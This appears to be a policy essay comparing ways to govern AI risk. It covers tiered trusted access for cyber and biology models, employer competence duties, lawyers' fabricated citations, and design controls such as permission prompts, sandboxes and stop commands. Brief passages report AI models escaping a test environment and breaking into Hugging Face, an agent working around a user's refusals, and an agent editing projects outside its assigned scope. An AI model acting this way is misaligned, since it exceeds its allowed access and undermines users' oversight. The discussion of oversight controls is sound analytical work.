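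In early April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release, so it gave the model to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number at about 40 and contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of verified individuals. Anthropic later said it had roughly 50 initial partners. Matin told reporters at the time that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

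OpenAI let people apply and tried to verify that they were genuine, while Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would do the most damage if somebody broke into it. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The contrast was weaker at the highest level of access, since OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group at first. Many of the thousands of users OpenAI accepted were getting fewer interruptions on existing models.

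By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That is good evidence that selected defenders can put such a model to use. It is weaker evidence of how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the model.

Anthropic then opened access in stages. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public but routed the riskier cyber and biology requests to an older model. In August it offered enterprise customers some of the benefit of the stronger model, by then Claude Mythos 5, without direct access. They could have it scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risk comes from a malicious user steering the model directly, and that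 a user who sees only a patch has little chance to do so.

People who need to direct the model apply to the Cyber Verification Program. The program used to have one level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, which cover Anthropic's recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or business registration; a description of the work; basic account security |
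| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Also evidence of an established security programme or testing business; background checks on staff; devices the organisation controls |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Also authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier does not allow; review together with the US government |

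Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Project Glasswing's members moved into that tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks organisations to attest that they have security controls such as background checks and managed devices, so part of the vetting relies on self-reporting.

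Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval does not affect the safeguards on biology. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, who may receive its finished reports but may not prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. If the company sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion.

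### Vetting in biology

Checks for biology need to be somewhat different, because a legitimate laboratory may employ someone who should not have access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The applicant has to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching.

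The terms make the institution responsible for watching its own staff. It must have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person in charge of insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund, and the institution must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. The contract thus gives OpenAI some of the liability protection that RealistSec's plan would give AI companies by law.

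This scheme loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general models. The company has a separate two-tier scheme for its specialised biology models, GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers frontier work and requires a further review. University laboratories in the United States can apply through their lead researcher, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

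Blocking a dangerous capability before a vetting scheme is ready also shuts out legitimate users. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic was still blocking professional biology and drug-development questions on its Fable models, which left biologists and chemists with the weaker Opus models. The company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

### Vetting compared with a driving test

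A driving examiner tests how well the candidate drives and doesn't ask where they plan to go. The AI companies' published requirements instead cover identity, purpose and security controls, and neither company requires an exam. A person with a valid passport and a plausible description of security work can get Blue or Defense Access without showing that they know how to use an AI agent safely.

Anthropic's Red Team tier comes closest to an exception. An in-house team can support its application with professional certificates such as the OSCP, which requires candidates to break into a set of test machines, or it can instead submit published research or an internal test report. Only a small testing firm without recognised credentials must employ certificate holders, and it needs just two, who could in principle qualify a team of 75. The certificates help show that the firm does the work it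 describes, but they don't check each operator.

Vetting only the users of dangerous capabilities is reasonable if the main danger is malice. A skilled burglar is worse than a clumsy one, so a test of skill would let through the wrong people. Such vetting does less to prevent accidents. A well-meaning tester may give an AI agent vague instructions that lead it to attack someone else's system.

OpenAI deals with that risk mainly by changing the model. In the summer of 2026, some of its models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. Johnson reports that the company used a simulation of the incident in training GPT-6 Cyber, so that the model would keep to the systems its user had named. OpenAI also advises Daybreak users to run agents in isolation, watch what they do and state exactly which systems they may touch. A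 short test could sensibly cover that advice. Experienced security teams probably know it already, but the case for testing individuals is stronger because they may have no colleague to check their settings.

### Companies as gatekeepers

A trusted-access scheme gives a private company a say in who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now their position also depends on which models they can get.

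OpenAI replies that it uses clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and intends to automate the decisions over time. In April it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. This reply works quite well for Blue, where much of the decision depends on whether an ID is genuine, but badly for the higher levels, because checking an ID can't measure an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

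Anthropic is more open about using judgement. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists five kinds of reason for turning an organisation down: the nature of its work, doubts about its identity, the country it operates in, the customers it serves and the tier it wants. The company considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spies or police. Governments usually make decisions like these, through export controls. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access, so Anthropic does not make those decisions alone. But the operator of a foreign power grid may then need US government cooperation to test its own defences with the strongest tools.

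Another complaint is that vetting disadvantages small defenders. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetting gives a head start to companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the underlying open-source software have no such budget and must deal with the flaws that automated tools find. Individual maintainers can apply on their own for Blue or Defense Access, but not for the tiers that allow serious exploit work, however skilled they are. The reason is probably the security requirements, since an organisation can check its staff's backgrounds, control their devices and divide sensitive duties between them, while someone working alone can do little of this.

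Both companies have responded with funding. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This funding helps defenders who could not pay, but it does not help unaffiliated researchers get a higher tier of access.

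Companies also make mistakes when they vet users. OpenAI has admitted to a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed access from some individual Blue accounts and told the users to apply again. It apologised and took responsibility for the error, but did not promise to restore their access. Applicants in some regions cannot get Daybreak. Both companies also warn that their safeguards may still block permitted work after a user has been approved.

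An applicant who thinks a decision is wrong can do little except try again. Anthropic accepts a new application after seven days and recommends sending stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind follow the instructions in the decision notice or write to support. The companies describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. They offer the repeated attempts that LaFollette wanted, but not an appeal to a different examiner. Labonne, by contrast, could challenge the loss of his driving certificate in court.

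These drawbacks may be easier to accept if the restrictions are temporary. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. How much they gain before then depends on how fast they can fix the flaws they find, and Anthropic already regards checking, reporting and patching as the slow part of the work.

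## The case for requiring competence at work rather than for access

Vetting users doesn't stop a well-meaning lawyer from filing a brief full of invented cases, or a recruiter from trusting a faulty ranking of applicants. Some people would leave access open and require competence from those who use AI for work with serious consequences. The employer or profession, which already has to answer for that work, would be responsible for ensuring that competence.

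The knowledge needed to catch an AI's mistakes differs from job to job, so it is hard to test with a single licensing exam. An employer, unlike a government examiner, knows what its staff use AI for, can watch them do it, and can take the task away from someone who does it badly.

### The forklift model

American forklift rules, which leave employers to test drivers, show how such a duty can work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, rewrote its training requirements in 1998 to reduce deaths and injuries, according to its *Powered Industrial Truck Operator Training*. How much training a driver needs depends on their existing skill, the types of truck they will drive and the hazards of the workplace, according to the Teamsters' *Powered Industrial Truck Training*, a trade-union guide.

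The employer then certifies the driver. The certificate names the driver and whoever carried out the training and evaluation, and gives the dates of both, as OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift)* explains. Unlike an operator licence, the certificate does not transfer automatically to a new employer, according to Mancomm's *Forklift Operator Training & Certification Requirements*. Under the text reproduced by J. J. Keller, a driver who changes jobs need not repeat earlier training, provided it suits the new truck and working conditions and an evaluation confirms that the driver is competent. Drivers need refresher training when they move to a different type of truck or when the workplace changes in a way that affects safety.

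A firm that applied the forklift rule to AI would train each employee on the specific tool and task, watch them use it, sign a record, and repeat the process when the tool or task changed. Repeating the process is the hardest step to copy, because a forklift stays much the same for years, whereas an AI company can replace the model behind an app overnight and an employee can give the same chatbot a new kind of task every day. Following the rule strictly might mean retraining staff several times a year. A workable version would need to define which changes require retraining.

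Employers may also have less reason to take the duty seriously for AI than for forklifts. A forklift accident happens on the employer's premises and often injures its workers, whereas a bad AI decision may hurt a job applicant who never finds out about it.

### The EU's duty of AI literacy

The EU's AI Act places a general duty of this kind on organisations. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. Its original wording, quoted by Data Protection Report (2025), required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible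 harms.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers a self-employed translator who uses AI for work but not a person who asks a chatbot about a holiday, because the definition of a deployer, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 4 never required an exam or defined a "sufficient" level of literacy. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission's 2025 guidance told organisations to record what they had done but did not ask for outside certification.

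Later that year the Commission proposed to drop the duty on companies and instead have the Commission and national governments encourage them to train their staff. In slides for national delegates, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it argued that the wording was vague and yet exposed companies to fines. The Council, which represents national governments, largely agreed. The European Parliament wanted companies to keep a weaker duty. It adopted its amendments in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. A negotiating draft of May 2026, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets out the positions side by side.

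| Version of Article 4 | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, to their best extent |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council's position, 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage them, as in the Commission's text; a new paragraph recalls the separate training duties for high-risk systems |
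| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |

The final law mostly follows Parliament's position. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". They must take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. They do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

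The old wording at least let a regulator ask whether a company's staff knew enough. Under the new wording, the regulator can ask only what the company did to help them learn, so a company might comply by running a course that taught its staff very little. Lawmakers explained in the recitals that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. That reasoning is fair for a five-person bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but less convincing for a hospital.

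Companies still have some reason to train people properly. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that they don't need a standardised course, an outside certificate or an AI officer, but warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Enforcement of Article 4 also began on schedule. According to the Commission's published answers, quoted by 9am.works (2026), national authorities supervise the duty and may impose penalties from 2 August 2026.

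### A stricter duty for high-risk systems

Article 26(2) of the Act comes closer to the forklift rule. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. They monitor the system and overrule it when needed. The Act sets no exam for the role, so the organisation must judge who is competent, as a warehouse owner does with forklift drivers.

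No examiner could supply the last item on that list. A recruiter may notice that a screening tool marks down older applicants but be unable to act on it if the manager has told everybody to follow the tool's ranking. Only the employer can let the recruiter ignore the ranking, which is a good argument for putting the duty on employers.

The 2026 amendment kept this duty (Lewis Silkin, 2026) but delayed it. For uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Until those dates, no system legally counts as high-risk.

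Even then, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could start using a screening tool in November 2027 and never come under Article 26(2) as long as the tool's design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Lawyers and the duty of competence

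The stricter demands on a lawyer who drafts a brief with an ordinary chatbot come from the profession and the courts, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of US lawyers, applied its ethics rules to these tools in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers must reasonably understand what the tool they use can and cannot do, but they need not become AI experts. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task, and they remain responsible for what they file. Managers in law firms must set clear policies on AI and see that their staff are trained. The opinion is advisory, since state authorities license and discipline lawyers, but most states base their ethics rules on the ABA's.

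This resembles the forklift rule, except that nobody has to watch a lawyer use the tool and sign a certificate before the lawyer relies on it for a client.

The legal profession's most visible problem with AI is fabricated citations. A language model can invent a court case with a plausible name, reference number and quotation, and a lawyer who does not look it up may present it to a judge as real. Lawyers who sign a document filed in a US federal court already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Some judges also require a statement about AI. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes one version, in which lawyers and people representing themselves certify either that they used no generative AI or that a human checked what it wrote. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule in 2023 and dropped it the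 following year.

Sanctions have become harsher. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first such case to become widely known, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama thought a fine would be too weak, observing that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

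### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court dealt with material that AI had fabricated. Each entry records who used the AI, which tool they used, what was wrong and what the court did. In June 2026 the database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States had 1,116 of them, Canada 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59.

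Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software, downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 US entries. Lawyers were involved in 587, and about 20 named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, which leaves roughly 885 by people without a lawyer. The split had barely changed since the start of June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60% self-represented to 40% lawyers.

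The number of cases has grown quickly. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit cited 239 American cases involving lawyers. Eight months later, Vaquill AI counted more than twice as many, though the two may have used different definitions. Some of the growth could come from judges and opponents checking citations more carefully, or from more people sending cases to Charlotin, who relies partly on public submissions.

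### What the lawyers' record shows

Lawyers who cite cases invented by AI are evidence against the idea that a licence makes people careful. They have passed a hard exam, owe their clients a duty of competence and can lose their livelihood. They also know how to look up a case, as any law student does. When *Mata* was in the news, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that hope naive. Even judges have been caught out, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

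These lawyers most likely knew how to check and didn't, because they were in a hurry or the text looked right. An exam on AI would do little about that, but a fixed procedure, like the military's checklists, might do more. For example, a firm could require someone other than the author to open every cited case before it files anything.

Supporters of work-based competence can reply that the courts have mostly not tried it. A sanction comes after a false citation has wasted the time of the judge and the other side. A certificate about AI comes a little earlier, but courts usually find out whether it is true only after the filing, and the lawyer has already vouched for the law by signing the filing. The bar exam was not designed to test the use of AI either. The record is therefore better evidence against relying on general qualifications and punishment than against training people on the tool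 and evaluating them before they use it. Researchers have tested such training in trials with physicians.

The failure rate also can't be calculated from the database, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI or how often. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 587 cases over more than three years would amount to fewer than one lawyer in 2,000, even if each case involved a different lawyer. But the database covers only court decisions, not all fake citations, according to Charlotin's description in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, so the true rate could be much higher.

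For the same reason, the 60% share does not show that people without a lawyer are more careless than lawyers. The two groups may use AI for different shares of their filings. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, found no prosecutors in the 114 US cases involving lawyers that it drew from the database. Prosecutors' offices may supervise them better, or prosecutors may have used AI less.

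This approach has a bigger gap when people represent themselves. They account for most of the American cases and can lose a home if they lose a lawsuit, yet they have no employer to train them and no profession to discipline them. Courts can make them sign a certificate and can fine them, but these litigants have no licence to revoke. It may work better to check the filings themselves. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and a court that ran one on every filing could catch many invented cases whether or not the filer was competent.

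## The case for regulating the machine and its maker

Some people think most AI safety should work like an automatic citation checker, which works even when the person filing a document is careless. They expect users to hurry, guess and forget even when well trained, and they want machines that make those lapses harmless. That puts the main duty on the maker, since users cannot reposition a car's pedals or retrain a chatbot's model.

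### How controls became standard

The Henry Ford's *Ford Model T Controls, 1912* explains that the car's three pedals worked the gears, reverse and the brake, while a lever by the steering wheel worked the throttle. The brake was the right-hand pedal, where a driver today expects the accelerator. A 1916 Cadillac already had the clutch, brake and accelerator in today's order, but The Autopian doubts that Cadillac was trying to set a standard. The company had found an arrangement that worked, and it caught on.

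During the Second World War, well-trained pilots kept crashing mechanically sound B-17 bombers on landing because the controls were badly arranged. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' medical laboratory, noticed that the controls for the wing flaps and the landing gear sat side by side and were almost indistinguishable, so pilots who meant to raise the flaps were raising the wheels. On the C-47 transport plane, these controls were further apart and worked differently, and pilots did not make this mistake. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), this virtually eliminated the confusion, and the shapes became standard around the world.

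In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected accounts of 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls. Practically all pilots, "regardless of experience or skill", reported making such errors sometimes. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper report on an air force study of the period, attributed half of the errors to pilots using the wrong control. Accounts from memory cannot show how often pilots made these errors, but they do show that skill did not eliminate them. Fitts and Jones recommended simpler controls, standard positions and interlocks, which block an action until the operator has done something else.

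Training can even make matters worse when controls differ. Machine Design gives the example of two bombers, the B-25 and the B-26, whose landing-gear levers worked in opposite directions, so a habit learned in one was a mistake in the other. Software may have similar problems. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the pair's error categories to other machines and found that people made very similar control errors in cars and on computers.

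### What the law of 1966 did

Early automatic cars from General Motors arranged the gears in the order park, neutral, drive, low, reverse, so a driver who reached for low and pushed too far got reverse. According to Gear Patrol's *Ever Wonder Why Your Car's Shifter Goes P-R-N-D?*, the company reportedly still defended this order in 1956, arguing that too many cars on the road already had it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader campaigned against it, and by 1966 all the American carmakers had put neutral between reverse and drive.

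Federal Standard 102 then made that compulsory. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires that a steering-column lever move clockwise from neutral to a forward gear. Standard 101 requires the main controls to be within reach of a driver wearing a seat belt, and specifies their labels.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 authorized these standards. It was part of the reform that Walther mistook for the start of driver licensing, perhaps because a companion law, the Highway Safety Act, pushed states to improve their driver education and testing.

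Progress towards standard controls can reverse. Many carmakers have moved functions from buttons and stalks to touchscreens, which drivers have to look at. Since 2026 Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, has rewarded physical controls for basic functions such as the indicators, wipers, hazard lights and horn. Its criteria are not law, so a manufacturer may still put the wipers on a screen, but it loses points for doing so.

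### The brake-shift interlock

In the 1980s many American drivers, especially those with an Audi 5000, reported that their cars had suddenly accelerated from a standstill and that the brake had done nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, rarely found a defect that could explain it. Its investigators concluded that most of these drivers had mistaken the accelerator for the brake and pressed harder when the car moved forward.

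Wolfgang Reinhart of NHTSA set out the evidence on sudden acceleration in a paper in *The Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles* (1994). The agency received no reports of it in cars with manual gearboxes, which will not move off unless the driver has found both the clutch and the accelerator. In tests, the brakes could stop a car even at full throttle, except for a few very powerful cars that might only slow to walking pace. Drivers over 70 and people in borrowed or newly acquired cars had more than their share of these accidents. In the worst accident, in April 1992, a car ran into Washington Square Park in New York, killing five people and injuring 26. The driver said she had been pushing the brake pedal, but witnesses saw no brake lights.

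A driving test does little to prevent this kind of accident, because the driver already knows which pedal is which. Reinhart judged that the best remedy was a lock that holds the gear lever in park until the driver presses the brake. Cars with the lock had fewer reported accidents of this kind than comparable cars without it. The reports were voluntary and rose with press coverage, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

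Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still rejects the agency's explanation of the Audi cases. The lock's record is evidence against his view, because a device that made drivers press the brake should have changed very little if they already had a foot on it, as they reported.

Congress made the lock compulsory in 2008 for a different reason, mainly to stop children from shifting a car out of park and letting it roll away. This made law of a promise carmakers had made in 2006 to fit the lock to all their vehicles by September 2010. Most vehicles already had it when NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2010) added the requirement to the agency's rules. The law's main effect was to bind the remaining manufacturers and stop anyone from dropping the lock later.

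### Three Mile Island

Instruments can also mislead operators into taking the right action for a situation that does not exist. In the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones also analysed 270 errors that pilots had made in reading instruments.

The operators on duty at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 held federal licences. Early that morning a valve opened to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had stopped sending power to open it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought from a gauge reading that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were protecting the reactor. More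 than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the important ones. About half of the reactor core melted.

President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the control room, so the case supports design and training together. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the real position of such valves and review their control rooms, and made operators' training and examinations stricter.

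People who supervise AI agents face a problem like that of the misleading light, because an agent's report of an action doesn't prove that the agent took it. In a 2026 survey of software practitioners, 62.6% said they sometimes doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed.

### Standard controls for AI

AI has no agreed equivalent of the brake pedal. The most likely candidates are a stop command, permission prompts, an undo function, sandboxes and safe defaults. Coding agents already have versions of most of these, but they differ from product to product, as the controls in early cars did.

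Permission prompts, in which an agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, are the easiest to judge because researchers have asked people how they use them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, "I'm not going to read anything."

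People tend to flatter themselves in surveys, so real behaviour is probably worse. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. They also cite a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

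About 70% of the survey's respondents had worked in IT for at least six years. Nearly all of them would have passed a basic competence test, and many would still have clicked "allow" without reading. This is the best evidence so far that Fitts and Jones's finding about skilled pilots applies to users of AI.

A prompt that looks the same whether the agent wants to read a file or delete a folder has the same flaw as the B-17's levers. The practitioners already treat these requests differently, with 98.1% more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds and 76.6% looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and require a stronger confirmation if it can't, which would make requests easier to tell apart, roughly as Chapanis did with the levers.

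A good undo function would reduce an agent's need to ask before acting. One interviewee kept backups and used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to make an agent's mistakes reversible. But backups can't recall an email or a bank transfer, and a prompt is most useful before actions like these.

A stop command should halt an agent and any other agents it has started, and should take priority over every other instruction. NHTSA once proposed a similar rule for cars that would have required the brake to override the accelerator. The effect of refusing a single request is less clear. An interviewee who had refused several requests found that the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and could not tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Users therefore need separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

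A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The user sets one boundary in advance instead of making hundreds of small decisions, and 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions inside a sandbox. But an agent can still do things the user doesn't want within that boundary. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Agents can also escape, as OpenAI's models did from a test environment in the summer of 2026.

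Safe defaults protect even people who do not know that a danger exists. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, build each one twice. One prompt described only the application, while the other added a fixed paragraph of security requirements, such as storing passwords safely and checking user input. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

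The paragraph cut security findings per application by 35%, and the reduction was about the same for both agents. Serious findings in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. The user did not have to understand the paragraph for it to work, and a developer could build it into the product. Andročec asks why agents do not behave this way without being told.

The paragraph also led the agents to roughly double the number of outside software packages that the applications relied on, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some agents added login systems to applications that had no users. Much of the rise in warnings resulted from which packages the agents picked. Twelve applications met the same requirements with simpler packages and had no serious warnings, while 67 others averaged about five each. When an expert chooses a default badly, everybody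 gets the same flaw, so somebody competent still has to choose it. The scanners also found only possible weaknesses, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them.

### Testing the system instead of the user

A person who asks an AI agent to build a website is more like a taxi passenger than a driver, because they specify the result and leave the work to the agent. Taxi passengers don't have to pass a driving test, so if the comparison is right, the AI should be tested rather than the user.

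Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, has proposed a driving test for self-driving cars (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). A car would have to show that it could turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign and give way to a small pedestrian. Liu said that Europe and China already used independent testers, while the United States let companies certify themselves. He accepted that no test could prevent every crash. The purpose would be to keep the worst systems off the road, much as the existing test does with human drivers.

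Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that human operators vary, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in all of them, but testing each one in depth would cost too much. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a regulator can justify spending months on an examination whose result covers every copy, but a fault that the examiners miss reaches every user at once. Lohn thought licensing AI like an operator was promising but not a near-term option, because the tests that existed in 2020 assumed a human candidate.

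Testing in advance is also limited because, as Lohn stresses, an AI makes its decisions while people are using it, after the test is over, and may meet situations that nobody thought to include. One response, already used for automated vehicles, is to approve a small number of systems in confined places and watch how they perform. This amounts to graduated licensing with the AI as the learner. Such a scheme would need a rule for updates, because one model's good record is weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

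A general-purpose model would be harder to examine than a car, because people use it for so many different tasks. Someone would have to choose the tasks, set a pass mark and show that models that fail do more harm in ordinary use than models that pass. If the questions were public, developers could train their models to do well on them.

The passenger comparison fits some users much better than others. A safe taxi can still take a burglar to a burglary, and testing how well an AI system performs likewise doesn't address malicious use unless the test also covers what the system refuses to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose and then takes the drug is more like a driver than a passenger, because they decide whether to act on the answer. Even a model that had passed every test would sometimes be wrong, and people are prone to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers.

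### Licensing the developer

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. Both wanted to require a licence for developing AI rather than for operating it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in reply, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor the data centres where companies train models. Monitoring would get harder as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1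 million. Licensing would therefore delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

They also expected licensing to make some risks worse by leaving only a handful of developers. If thousands of apps depend on one model, a single weakness in it exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects may be rejected everywhere. The few licensed companies would also gain more influence over the regulator and over what speech is acceptable.

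The argument about enforcement is strongest against a rule on who may train a model and weaker against a rule on what companies may sell, because a firm with millions of customers cannot hide its product. The argument about concentration applies to both rules, since any approval process costs a small company relatively more than a large one.

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, overseeing more than three million radio licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he writes that broadcasting licences began as a way to protect the public and ended up protecting the businesses that held them. Licensing also did not stop all unlicensed broadcasting. The FCC once shut down a pirate station run with a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expected open-source models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

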